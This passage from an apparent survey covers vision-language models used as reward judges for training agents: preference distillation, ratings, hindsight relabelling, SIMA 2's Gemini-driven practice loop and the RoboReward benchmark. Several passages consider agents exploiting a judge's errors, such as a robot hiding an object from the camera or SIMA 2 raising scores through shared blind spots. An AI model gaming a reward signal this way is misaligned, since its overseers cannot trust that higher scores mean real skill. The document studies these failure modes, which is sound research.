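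Other faults had little to do with cosine similarity. As the policy changes, any judge can encounter unfamiliar behaviour. The instructions can also be poor. In the three Montezuma rooms, agents driven by novelty found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, while the others followed an expert's instructions to use a ladder and a conveyor belt. Even when the judge made no errors, agents that relied only on the instructions learned more slowly than those that relied only on novelty.

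Judges newer than CLIP also approve too easily. *VLAW* (2026), a robotics project, found that the text-generating model Qwen3-VL-4B was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robotics model gave full marks even though a toy monkey was still hanging above its towel. VLAW addressed the problem with a threshold similar to BiMI's, counting a rollout as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This sharply reduced the false positives among 40 hand-labelled rollouts.

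## Distilling preferences and comments into smaller models

A VLM that generates text can pick which of two images is closer to the goal, and training on these choices requires no score or threshold. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots this way, using the method of Christiano and colleagues but replacing the human contractors with a VLM. A small reward model learns from the VLM's choices, so the VLM is needed only occasionally. Other projects have distilled ratings, descriptions and written comments. In each case, some of the judge's errors are more likely than others to pass to the smaller model.

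### From two images to a reward

The user supplies one sentence, such as "to open the drawer". The policy and the reward model both start out random, and training repeats this cycle:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores the camera images.
2. At regular intervals, the program draws random pairs from the stored images.
3. The VLM describes both images and explains whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
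4. A second prompt repeats this analysis and asks for a choice: 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 if there is no clear difference. The program discards the pairs marked −1.
5. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far, and the program recomputes the rewards for all stored experience.
6. The policy trains on the new rewards.

For the drawer task, the VLM compared 40 pairs after every 4,000 steps of practice, up to a limit of 20,000 pairs. The prompts differed between tasks only in the sentence describing the goal. When Wang and colleagues merged the two prompts into one that asked for an immediate choice, the agents did worse on three of the four tasks tested.

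The reward model learns from the choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into the probability of a preference. If r(A) and r(B) are its current rewards for images A and B, then

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The loss for the pair is −ln P(the VLM's choice). Suppose A shows a closed drawer and B a half-open one, and the reward model gives A 0.1 and B 0.5. The probability that B is preferred is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. The loss is 0.51 if the VLM chose B and 0.91 if it chose A. Training on the choice of B raises r(B) and lowers r(A). When r(B) is 0.9 and r(A) is −0.3, the probability is 77% and the loss is 0.26.

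### Why comparisons did better than scores

The seven test tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, three tasks for a simulated robot arm (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole), and three with soft or liquid materials (folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling). Gemini-Pro made the comparisons for every task except folding the cloth, which it judged poorly. GPT-4V made the comparisons for that task, but only 500 of them because of a usage quota.

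Wang and colleagues compared their agents with others trained on similarity scores from CLIP or two other models, or on raw scores between 0 and 1 from the same VLM. Their method did best of these on all seven tasks, and the CLIP agents solved only the pole task. On every task except the cloth task, agents trained on the VLM's choices matched or beat agents whose preferences came from the simulator's ground-truth reward. They did better at sweeping the cube, possibly because the hand-written reward for that task also rewarded grasping the cube, which the robot didn't need to do.

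The raw-score agents had the same VLM and the same number of queries, so the difference in results came from the form of the question. In the drawer task, the VLM gave most images a score of 0, and the reward model trained on those scores probably learned to predict 0 for everything. A comparison can still distinguish two failed attempts if one drawer is slightly further open.

The comparisons contained errors too. Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how much the two images differed in true progress. The VLM was generally wrong or undecided less often when the difference was larger. Its mistakes were therefore mostly on near-ties, where choosing the wrong image does little harm. The learned reward was noisy along an expert's trajectory, but in two of the three robot-arm tasks it was still highest where the task was most complete.

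The experimental conditions made the VLM's judgements easier. Wang and colleagues moved the camera to give a clear view of the object, started the gripper close to it, and made the robot arm invisible in the images. With the arm invisible, the robot could not have learned the trick of hiding the object from the camera with its hand. For real robots, they suggest editing the arm out of the picture. They also recommend examining a policy's behaviour before using it where safety matters, because it may inherit the VLM's biases.

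*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) removes the intermediate model and trains the policy directly on a VLM's preferences.

### Ratings, and two problems with them

A comparison provides little information for the computation it takes, since the VLM has to process two rollouts to produce one choice. If both are equally bad, the VLM may choose one without good reason, or answer −1, which wastes the query. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Gemini-1.5-Pro to rate one image or short segment at a time, for instance as bad, average or good. Its method, ERL-VLM, divides the reward model's scores into one range per rating and trains the model so that its scores fall in the ranges matching the VLM's ratings.

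Early in training, nearly every rating is "bad", so many batches contain no other rating and the reward model learns to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues included examples of each rating in every batch and gave rare ratings more weight in the loss.

The other problem is that some ratings are wrong. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the VLM's rating. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few absurd ratings can dominate training. Luu and colleagues replaced it with the mean absolute error, which here equals 2(1 − p) and can't exceed 2. As p falls from 50% to 1%, the cross-entropy rises from 0.7 to 4.6, while the absolute error nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.98. This change improved the agents more than any of their others.

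With the same number of VLM queries, ERL-VLM and RL-VLM-F were about equal at opening the drawer, but ERL-VLM did clearly better at most other tasks. The gap was widest in ALFRED, a simulated household with 20 tasks. There, a budget of 1,500 queries left only 75 comparisons per task, and RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing. The robot-arm comparison is less certain, because each result averages three runs and Luu and colleagues could not reproduce RL-VLM-F's published performance in the ball task. They also tested a real robot arm, using 50 human demonstrations per task. The arm opened a drawer in 60% of attempts when it trained on the learned reward, 37% when it received a reward only at the end of each demonstration, and 23% when it just imitated the demonstrations.

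Ratings reintroduced some task-specific engineering, because the best number of rating levels varied by task. Two levels worked best for sweeping the cube into the hole, where the outcome is obvious, and three worked best for the drawer task. Performance on both tasks was worse with four levels. With two or four levels, Gemini sometimes gave an open drawer one of the lowest ratings, which Luu and colleagues attribute to a bias in the model.

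### Random errors and repeated ones

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what happens to wrong labels. Suppose that over many similar pairs the VLM prefers the more open drawer in a share q of cases. The loss is smallest when the reward model's probability equals q, which means that

r(more open) − r(less open) = log(q ÷ (1 − q)).

If the VLM is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, the reward gap is 1.39. At 60%, the gap falls to 0.41, but the more open drawer still gets the higher reward, so the policy learns to pull. With enough labels, the small model can therefore rank these drawers more reliably than the VLM does in any single answer.

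Now suppose that the VLM is right 80% of the time overall, but always prefers a drawer with a shadow that makes it look open. For those pairs, q is close to 0, and the reward model learns the wrong order with high confidence. More labels strengthen the error. A loss that tolerates unusual labels doesn't help, because these labels match the reward model's predictions once it has learned the pattern.

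Repeating a query can show whether a judge's errors are random or recurring. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate the images from expert trajectories ten times. Excluding those rated "average", the ratings matched the simulator's record of success 90% of the time for the cube, 67% for the ball and 65% for the drawer. The ratings stayed largely the same across repetitions, which Luu and colleagues present as reassuring. But if a third of the ratings are wrong and the ratings rarely change, most of those errors must be recurring. The agents learned to open the drawer anyway. One possible reason is that Gemini placed the boundary between open and closed differently from the simulator, which would produce many wrong ratings without rewarding the robot for closing the drawer.

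### Describing what the agent did

*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest experiment on label errors. It used a VLM to describe what the agent had done after each attempt, rather than to give preferences or ratings. If an agent tries to lift a banana and lifts a toy plane instead, the attempt failed, but it is still a good example of how to "lift a plane". Relabeling attempts this way is called hindsight experience replay, and it turns failures into training data, provided that something can supply the new description.

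Sumers and colleagues started with an agent that could lift things in the simulated house used by Du and colleagues but had never encountered the names of the ten test objects. They told it to lift "an object" about 10,000 times. After each attempt, the VLM Flamingo answered the question "What is this object?" from the final image. Its answer became the instruction for that attempt, and the agent trained to imitate its own movements under the new instruction. The method needed one VLM answer per training attempt. Once trained, the agent, which had 57 million parameters, ran without Flamingo, which had 80 billion.

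Before this training, the agent lifted the requested object 7.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Afterwards it succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 97.9% for an agent trained on perfect labels. Asking a different question about the same images could train an agent for a different task. In a test with five objects in varying colours, asking about colour produced an agent that found the right colour in 80.6% of attempts.

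Only 54.7% of Flamingo's answers contained the right name, so Sumers and colleagues added 32 worked examples to the prompt. This raised the share to 77.2%, but the agent trained on these better labels did worse, succeeding 52.9% of the time.

The wrong answers explain this. Without examples, Flamingo might call the racket a ping-pong paddle, but that label did little harm because no test instruction mentioned one. With examples, Flamingo nearly always chose one of the ten names, and when the lifted object was hard to make out, it often named something in the background. Those labels taught the agent to lift the wrong object in response to a word used in the later tests.

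The examples did make Flamingo's confidence more informative. When Sumers and colleagues discarded the less confident half of the labels, the success rate rose from 52.9% to 78.6% for the agent trained on labels made with examples, but only from 64.4% to 66.1% for the agent trained on labels made without them. Across the ten objects and four sets of labels, the precision of a label (how often attempts labelled "car" really involved a car) predicted the agent's success far better than overall accuracy did. Wrongly labelling an attempt "car" works like a false positive, which was also the more harmful kind of error in the Montezuma experiments.

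### Comments that select actions to imitate

In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) distilled a language model's comments on individual actions. GPT-4 could not see the environment, so a program described each scene in words. GPT-4 then read 20 steps of an attempt, decided whether the agent was on the right track, and listed the steps that had helped. A model with 770 million parameters learned to predict these judgements for single steps. As the agent practised, this smaller model picked out the helpful actions, and the agent trained to imitate them.

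GPT-4 produced about 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for each benchmark, and training the policy then required no more calls to GPT-4. In a competing method, GPT-4 used the same number of output tokens to name the best next action, and the agent imitated those suggestions. The three benchmarks were ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form; ScienceWorld, which has simple science experiments; and Touchdown, where the agent follows directions through street photographs. The table gives the share of tasks completed in environments not used in the original training.

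| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 acting on its own | 3.0% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Adding actions suggested by GPT-4 | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Adding actions selected by the feedback model | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| The same, after one round of practice in the new environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |

These results support the premise that judging is easier than acting. GPT-4 almost never completed a task itself, and its suggestions made the agent worse on two benchmarks, but its comments improved the agent on all three. The equal budgets favour comments somewhat, because one short list of helpful steps labels up to 20 actions. Most of the improvement came when the small model judged actions in unfamiliar environments without GPT-4 or new demonstrations (last row).

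The small model did not always reproduce GPT-4's judgements well. Zhong and colleagues measured agreement by the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect match and falls when the model misses actions or selects wrong ones. The score was 93.2 in ALFWorld and 83.7 in ScienceWorld, but only 43.9 in Touchdown. A second version of the small model also explained its choices, so that a person could check which actions the agent was about to imitate. Its agreement with GPT-4 was one or two points lower.

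### Which feedback can models give?

One of the same researchers later co-wrote *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (Li and Zhong, 2025), which measured the quality of such feedback directly by comparing models' answers with those of an optimal or expert policy in six environments. Li and Zhong tested five kinds of feedback: whether an action is the best one, which of two actions is better, what the agent should do next, which state it should aim for next, and how to correct a movement. The table shows the accuracy of the weakest language model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed by that of the strongest, DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

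| Environment | Is this action best? | Which of two is better? | What should come next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking (grid) | 61% / 98% | 33% / 100% | 68% / 100% |
| Door Key (grid) | 78% / 100% | 66% / 98% | 44% / 99% |
| Four Rooms (grid) | 59% / 81% | 59% / 75% | 32% / 78% |
| HierarchyCraft (crafting) | 81% / 91% | 51% / 89% | 58% / 78% |
| ALFWorld (household text) | 76% / 76% | 49% / 83% | 60% / 83% |
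| Robot arm lifting an object | 47% / 46% | 55% / 56% | 1% / 0% |

Yes-or-no answers and preferences were generally easier to give than advice, especially for models that don't reason at length. But the scores in the first column overstate how well weak models judge. Door Key has five actions, so if only one is best, a judge that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time, more often than Llama 8B was.

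R1 was nearly perfect in the simplest grids but did no better than guessing on the robot arm's movements. Each language model's corrections to those movements were right at most 12% of the time. When Li and Zhong replaced the written description of the robot with a picture, VLMs gave better yes-or-no answers and preferences than the language models had. The robot questions were also harder than those in RL-VLM-F, where the VLM compared the results of many movements rather than judging a single small one.

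Worked examples, hints about the environment's rules and guiding questions helped larger models and reasoning models most, but none of them helped everywhere. With worked examples, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's preferences in HierarchyCraft rose from 51% to 93%, but the accuracy of its yes-or-no answers in Four Rooms fell from 69% to 50%.

The small models tended to call good actions bad, and when comparing two actions they favoured the first. In distillation, the preference for the first action would largely average out if the pairs were randomly ordered, because the reward model isn't given the order and the bias acts like random noise. The tendency to reject good actions would remain because it depends on the actions themselves, and the small model would learn it.

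Li and Zhong did not train policies on this feedback. They call for research on how to do so efficiently, because the feedback was accurate in many environments without hand-written rewards or human demonstrations. They also want better feedback for complex and continuous environments, where rewards are hardest to write and the models they tested did worst.

### When the teacher stops helping

Feedback can also lose its value while a student learns from it. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models learning to program and answer science questions. In an existing method, SDPO, the student writes an answer and receives a critique, such as an error message from a failed test. The teacher is the same model with the critique added to its prompt. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards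 the teacher's, so that the student learns to answer as the teacher does without seeing the critique.

This method doesn't train the teacher to use critiques better. Li and colleagues tracked how much the student could still learn from the teacher by comparing the probability of an answer given the critique, q, with its probability without the critique, π. The signal for each answer is β log(q ÷ π), where β is a constant, and the margin is the average signal for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. If the critique doubles the probability of correct answers and halves that of wrong ones, the margin is about 1.39β. In the programming runs, SDPO's margin shrank rapidly, so the student had less and less to learn from the teacher.

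Their remedy, variational policy distillation, also trains the teacher. After every five student updates, the teacher gets one update that trains it to raise the probability of answers that turned out to be correct and lower that of wrong ones. The margin then grew during training. The programming score was 49.6%, compared with 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards. On science questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 74.3%, compared with 66.3% for SDPO and 69.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Updating the teacher after every student update, or only after every ten, lowered the science average to about 70%.

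This remedy requires knowing which answers were correct. Tests and answer keys provide this information for programming and science, but a VLM judge is most useful for tasks without such checks. Updating a robot's judge in the same way would require some human labels or another reliable record of success.

*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a student trained to match a teacher with feedback in its prompt can also pick up preferences of the teacher that the feedback gave no reason for. In experiments by Li and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning still did best on hard mathematics and on models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. SDPO collapsed in both cases, and training the teacher only delayed the collapse. Li and colleagues suspect that, in mathematics, imprecise critiques reinforced wrong steps and discouraged the student from exploring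 other solutions.

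## SIMA 2: Gemini sets the tasks and scores the attempts

In the experiments described so far, people chose the tasks that agents practised. In SIMA 2, a game-playing agent that Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, Gemini both proposes the tasks and scores recordings of the attempts. This produces training data without a person labelling or demonstrating anything. If the method worked in any environment, an agent could keep learning new skills for as long as it had somewhere to practise.

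### The agent before it practises alone

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal state. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model, that the team fine-tuned mostly on recordings of people playing. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning in its training environments, which included commercial games such as No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. The rewards at this stage came from programs that checked whether a task was complete.

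This agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, as judged by automatic checks and by human raters, with five raters per video. It had not yet trained on Gemini's scores.

Without the fine-tuning, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2 therefore tests the premise that judging is easier than acting, because its judge belongs to the same family as these models, which could do few of the tasks.

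### The practice loop

The self-improvement stage repeats four steps:

1. Gemini looks at the running game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from there.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A separate Gemini judge watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100 by a written rubric. Completing the task raises the score, and unnecessary actions lower it. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
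4. The scored attempt goes into a store of experience, on which the next version of the agent trains.

The task setter can also use the judge's scores to focus on the agent's weak skills. For example, the agent struggled with the crafting menu in the Viking survival game ASKA, which looks unlike the menus in the training games, until Gemini set it many tasks that involved using the menu.

The SIMA Team adjusted the rubric until the judge's scores matched human preferences between pairs of recordings in a small dataset. It gives no figure for the agreement and mentions no separate recordings for testing it. Matching these preferences is also weak evidence that the cut-off at 50 is right. A judge that gives a successful attempt 80 and a failed one 60 ranks them as a person would, but counts both as successes. The team had also collected yes-or-no success ratings from people, but it mentions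 only the pairs when describing how it adjusted the rubric. Because the score mixes completion with directness, it can't be read as a probability of success, so even a perfect ranking would leave the false-positive rate unknown.

Neither the technical report nor Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), says what happens to low-scoring attempts. The announcement says only that the store of experience lets the agent improve on tasks it previously failed. The agent might retry a task until some attempts score well and train on those alone, or the training might also make the actions in low-scoring attempts less likely. A false negative would only waste a good attempt under the first method, but under the second it would teach the agent to avoid actions that worked.

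### Gains in ASKA and in generated worlds

The team ran the loop in two environments that the agent had not trained in before. In one, the game ASKA, the agent first practised a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and walking to a rain collector, so that changes in the tasks could not affect its scores. It then practised tasks that Gemini chose as useful for advancing in the game.

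The other setting was Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from a description or an image. The agent practised in urban scenes, where one task was to find a lollipop in a candy store. The team also tested it in natural scenes.

| Test | Result after practice | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks in ASKA | Average score above 50 on every task, compared with fewer than a quarter of tasks before | Gemini judge |
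| Advancing through ASKA | Built a shelter within an hour, much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 got | Progress in the game, with a person giving the instructions |
| Urban Genie worlds, used for practice | Higher scores on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more | Gemini judge |
| Natural Genie worlds, not used for practice | Higher scores on most tasks | Gemini judge |

On the fixed ASKA tasks, the agent's average score was also higher than that of people with several hours' experience of the game. This is weak evidence that the agent played better, because only the agent had trained on this judge's scores and because the rubric penalizes detours that a player might think harmless.

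Three of the four results thus depend on the judge that supplied the training signal, and that judge's scores would rise whether the agent was learning the tasks or learning to exploit the judge's errors. The shelter is better evidence. The game lets a player build one only with the right materials and menu choices, so the agent must have learned some real skills. But the team reports how far the agent got, not a success rate over many attempts.

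The team had a stronger check for ASKA. It used programs that detected success from text on the screen to compare the original SIMA 2 with SIMA 1. It reports no results from these programs, and no human ratings, for the agent that had practised on Gemini's scores.

### One model family in three roles

In SIMA 2, Gemini sets the tasks and scores the attempts, and the agent is a fine-tuned Gemini model. Suppose the task setter, agent and judge all mistake the food silo in the game ASKA for the rain collector. The task is to go to the rain collector, the agent walks to the silo, and the judge gives it a high score. Training then reinforces the mistake, and nothing inside the loop would reveal it. A judge that could distinguish the two structures would have scored the same attempt close to zero.

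The choice of tasks could also narrow. If the judge can't detect whether a task succeeded, it may score every attempt low, and the task setter may treat the task as too hard for now, or it may score every attempt high, making the task look mastered. Either way, practice would shift towards tasks with easily visible outcomes, and the average score would rise as this happened.

The SIMA Team tested neither argument, and the evidence from elsewhere is indirect. In their November 2026 survey of self-improving embodied agents, Dong and colleagues warn that when the model that builds a test resembles the model that takes it, the two may share blind spots. They also describe a case in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot, counted a mug as hung on its peg because the two overlapped in the camera image. A second copy of Astra might well make the same mistake when shown that image. Judges from other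 companies might not help much either, since the result that Gupta and Joshi cite suggests that frontier judges make many of the same mistakes.

The survey compares 19 systems that generate tasks for agents. Only one checks, and only partly, whether its tasks help the agent acquire the intended ability. In another, OMNI-EPIC, the success checks can't distinguish a task that the environment makes impossible from one that the agent hasn't learned yet, so both end up in the same archive of failures.

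Shared errors did not, however, stop the agent from building a shelter, and a game corrects some of them, since an agent that collects the wrong material can't craft the next item. The judge also sees a whole recording afterwards, while the agent has to act quickly with a short memory. The judge can therefore catch mistakes that come from haste or forgetting, but it can't be expected to catch those that come from not knowing what a rain collector looks like. Judges can favour an agent's own account of its work, and this agent comments on its play ("I found a campfire"), but the SIMA Team describes its judge as rating the video.

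People could settle much of this by rating a sample of high-scoring attempts from each generation of the agent. If the share of false positives grew from one generation to the next, the agent would be learning the judge's errors.

### How far such loops have reached real robots

In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at NYU, calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode". He is open-minded about what SIMA 2 could mean for robots, and thinks the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

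The physical world is harder to train in than a game, partly because nobody can reload it. After each attempt, someone or something has to put the objects back. If a failed reset goes unnoticed, the next attempt starts from the wrong state and enters the training data under the wrong label. The robot systems that Dong and colleagues review therefore give the VLM much less freedom than Gemini had in ASKA. In SOAR, which was tested on five real robots, the VLM chose tasks from a fixed list.

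FIND comes closest to the SIMA 2 loop. After each attempt, a model judges the outcome and searches a human-designed library for a task that is possible in the current scene. Its judgment is the reward for reinforcement learning, which trains a correction to the actions of a frozen robot policy. Choosing tasks this way avoids resets as long as one task can start where another ended, but people still have to recover objects that the robot drops or knocks over.

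RoboClaw instead trains a second policy to undo each step, and fine-tunes its policies on data from both directions. Robo-COP retrains on useful segments of its attempts, including the parts of failed tasks that the robot completed correctly. This is one answer to the question the SIMA Team leaves open about low-scoring attempts.

The survey lists these three systems and Skill-Space Shooting as cases where a general-purpose model organized a policy's training on real rollouts. All four reuse the improved policy only on the task it practised, and only Robo-COP requires a new version to do no worse than the old one before keeping it. AutoRT let a model propose tasks for a fleet of robots from what each one saw, and it gathered more varied data than earlier hand-designed collections, but Dong and colleagues class it as task generation, not self-improvement. In their view, the evidence that a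 model's judgements can serve as a training signal on real robots is still limited to a few tasks.

### Why train a policy if the model can act?

Gemini, a general-purpose model, played poorly when the SIMA Team tested it, so there was an obvious reason to train a separate agent. For robots, the case for separate training became less obvious in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, issuing commands directly and without training on the tasks, ranked above all 40 public policies on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks. In a comparison of nine models on physical robot arms, measured performance doubled about every 54 days. The remaining reasons to train a separate policy are mostly speed, precision and cost.

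A large model can take tens of seconds for one call, while a trained robot policy can decide in about 0.2 seconds. On RoboDojo, 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion took an average of 55 minutes of computing, but this delay doesn't affect the benchmark results because the simulator pauses during each call. RT-Safe can keep the environment running while the model computes. Without the pauses, completion rates hardly changed, but the share of tasks finished without a safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. Concern about delays also led the SIMA Team to build its agent on Flash-Lite. The team also tried having the slower Gemini Pro issue instructions every few steps for SIMA 2 to carry out.

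Astra's results on RoboDojo fit this division. It succeeded in 31% of the benchmark's open-ended tasks, compared with 2% for DM0.5, the best public policy. In the precision tasks, it succeeded in only 4%, compared with 17% for DM0.5. On ten of the tasks, Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts when it issued the commands itself and in 24 when it corrected a trained policy's targets.

ZAP, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on rewards for progress in simulation, matched Astra's 96.7% success rate on a set of real tasks. ZAP cost $0.29 and took 146 seconds per task, while Astra cost $4.87 and took 397 seconds. Over 10,000 tasks, ZAP would save about $46,000, minus the cost of training, which can be large. PEAR, another model of the same size trained in simulation, needed about 50,000 hours of computing on H100-class chips. These figures show that a smaller trained model can save money and time,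 but not that a VLM's feedback is the best way to train one.

A model that can act can also provide demonstrations for training. In one experiment, a frontier model controlled a real robot arm, and a policy trained on half human and half model-generated demonstrations did as well as one trained on the same number of demonstrations, all from humans. Feedback is more useful than demonstrations when the policy has to outperform the model training it. For example, a model that is too slow or imprecise to push a plug into a socket can't demonstrate the movement, but it may still be able to tell whether the plug went in.

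## RoboReward and Robometer: judges trained for robots

Anyone who needs a judge for a robot can prompt a general-purpose model or fine-tune a smaller one on robot videos with known outcomes. Two projects in early 2026 fine-tuned judges and released them. *RoboReward*, by Tony Lee, Andrew Wagenmaker and four colleagues, appeared in January with a benchmark that other groups now use to test general-purpose models. *Robometer* followed in March with far more data, including many real failures.

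### Progress scores and the value of accuracy

Lee and colleagues first used a simulator to decide which kind of reward their judge should return. They used three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. They fine-tuned the VLM Qwen2.5-VL to watch a whole episode and predict one of three kinds of reward: a yes-or-no verdict, a progress score anywhere from 0 to 1, or a progress score from 1 to 5. The simulator supplied the correct rewards. Each fine-tuned model then provided the reward for a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. That policy turns random noise into movements. The training algorithm, DSRL, learns which noise to feed the policy and leaves the policy unchanged.

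Policies trained on either kind of progress score learned almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's own reward, while policies trained on the learned yes-or-no verdicts did clearly worse. The simulator's reward was also a yes or no, so the format alone can't explain the difference. The judge's mistakes probably explain it, because a wrong yes rewards a failure as a complete success, whereas a wrong progress score may be off by only one level. Lee and colleagues chose the 1-to-5 scale because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one.

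Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, also found that progress scores worked best in simulated tasks. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3-VL: one to estimate progress, one to recognize a completed task, and one to identify which of two frames was closer to the goal. In those tasks, policies refined with any of the three did better than policies that had only imitated demonstrations. But on a scale of eleven levels, the progress version picked the exact one only 13.9% of the time, when guessing would succeed about 9% of the time. Some of the misses may be due to faults in the labels, which were assigned as if progress rises steadily from the start of a video to its end.

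To find out how much accuracy matters, Lee and colleagues measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the judge's score and the correct one:

MAE = (1 ÷ N) × Σ |judge's score − correct score|.

If the correct scores for four rollouts are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the judge gives them 5, 4, 1 and 3, the errors are 0, 1, 0 and 2, so the MAE is 0.75. A judge that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2 if the correct scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5.

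They saved the reward model at several stages of its fine-tuning, measured each version's error on held-out episodes, and used each version to train policies until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.83. This supports the premise that better reward models train better policies. Baumli and colleagues had found the same for CLIP models of different sizes.

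The judges in this study were all versions of one model, from one with no fine-tuning to one that had finished training. They differed widely in accuracy and probably made similar kinds of mistakes. The correlation is therefore a weaker guide for comparing two finished judges from different makers with similar average error. The MAE also counts a score two levels too high the same as one two levels too low, although the Montezuma experiments suggest that overrating does more harm.

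### Turning successes into failures

Training a judge requires examples of failure, but robot datasets contain few because most recordings are demonstrations for robots to imitate. Lee and colleagues started from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on many kinds of robot. They took up to 1,200 episodes from each of its datasets, gave them the top score of 5, and used them to create examples of failure.

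Lee and colleagues did this partly by changing the instruction but not the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows success if that was the instruction. It shows only partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and no progress for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini described each video and planned commands for which it would deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A small language model wrote the commands, and GPT-5 mini checked them against a rubric in which a 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement and a 1 means it made no relevant change. Lee and colleagues also kept some instructions and cut the videos short, for example before the robot reached the pot.

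With such pairs, a judge can't learn to score a video by how competent the robot looks, because the same movements get a 5 under one instruction and a 1 under another. To include natural failures, Lee and colleagues added RoboArena, a set of robot rollouts that people had scored while comparing policies. They fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples. The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 further episodes with different task descriptions, and a person checked every label.

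Adding the manufactured failures to the training data lowered the smaller model's error on the whole benchmark from 1.450 to 0.845. With the relabelled videos but not the shortened ones, the error was 1.075. On the RoboArena episodes, however, the error was 0.806 with the manufactured failures and 0.797 without them. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single robot platform, are too narrow to train a general judge. But the benchmark's other failures were made the same way as those in the training data, so part of the gain may come from practice on the kind of failure being tested. In a relabelled or shortened video, the robot still moves like a skilled demonstrator and rarely drops or knocks over anything.

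### Twenty-two models on one test

Lee and colleagues had 22 models score rollouts from 1 to 5, given the video and the instruction. The table shows the errors of ten of these models.

| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
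| Qwen3-VL 8B, before robot training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before robot training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The overall figure is a plain average over 23 datasets, so the 1,000 RoboArena episodes count the same as 19 videos of an assistive arm from a German laboratory. RoboReward 8B had a lower error than the model it started from on 19 of the 23 datasets. Its error rose on three, most of all on Austin VIOLA, a dataset of household tasks, where it went from 0.700 to 1.200. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not trained on this data, had an error of 0.100 there.

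RoboReward's lead over GPT-5 mini is small, and GPT-5 mini had the lower error on 12 of the 23 datasets. GPT-5 mini also helped make RoboReward's training labels, in a multi-stage process that Lee and colleagues considered too slow to run while a robot learns. RoboReward is therefore partly distilled from GPT-5 mini, with about the same accuracy on this test, and is small enough for a laboratory to run itself.

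The labels may also help explain why GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5. GPT-5 mini had filtered out relabelled and shortened examples whose scores it judged wrong, and the person who checked the test set could read its reasoning. In the remaining borderline cases, GPT-5 mini's scores therefore probably match the labels. This advantage should be smaller on RoboArena, where the original scores came from people, yet GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5 there too.

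Larger and newer models were not reliably more accurate on this benchmark. Error fell from 1.607 for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 0.991 for the largest. But the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was no better than the 8-billion-parameter version, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5.

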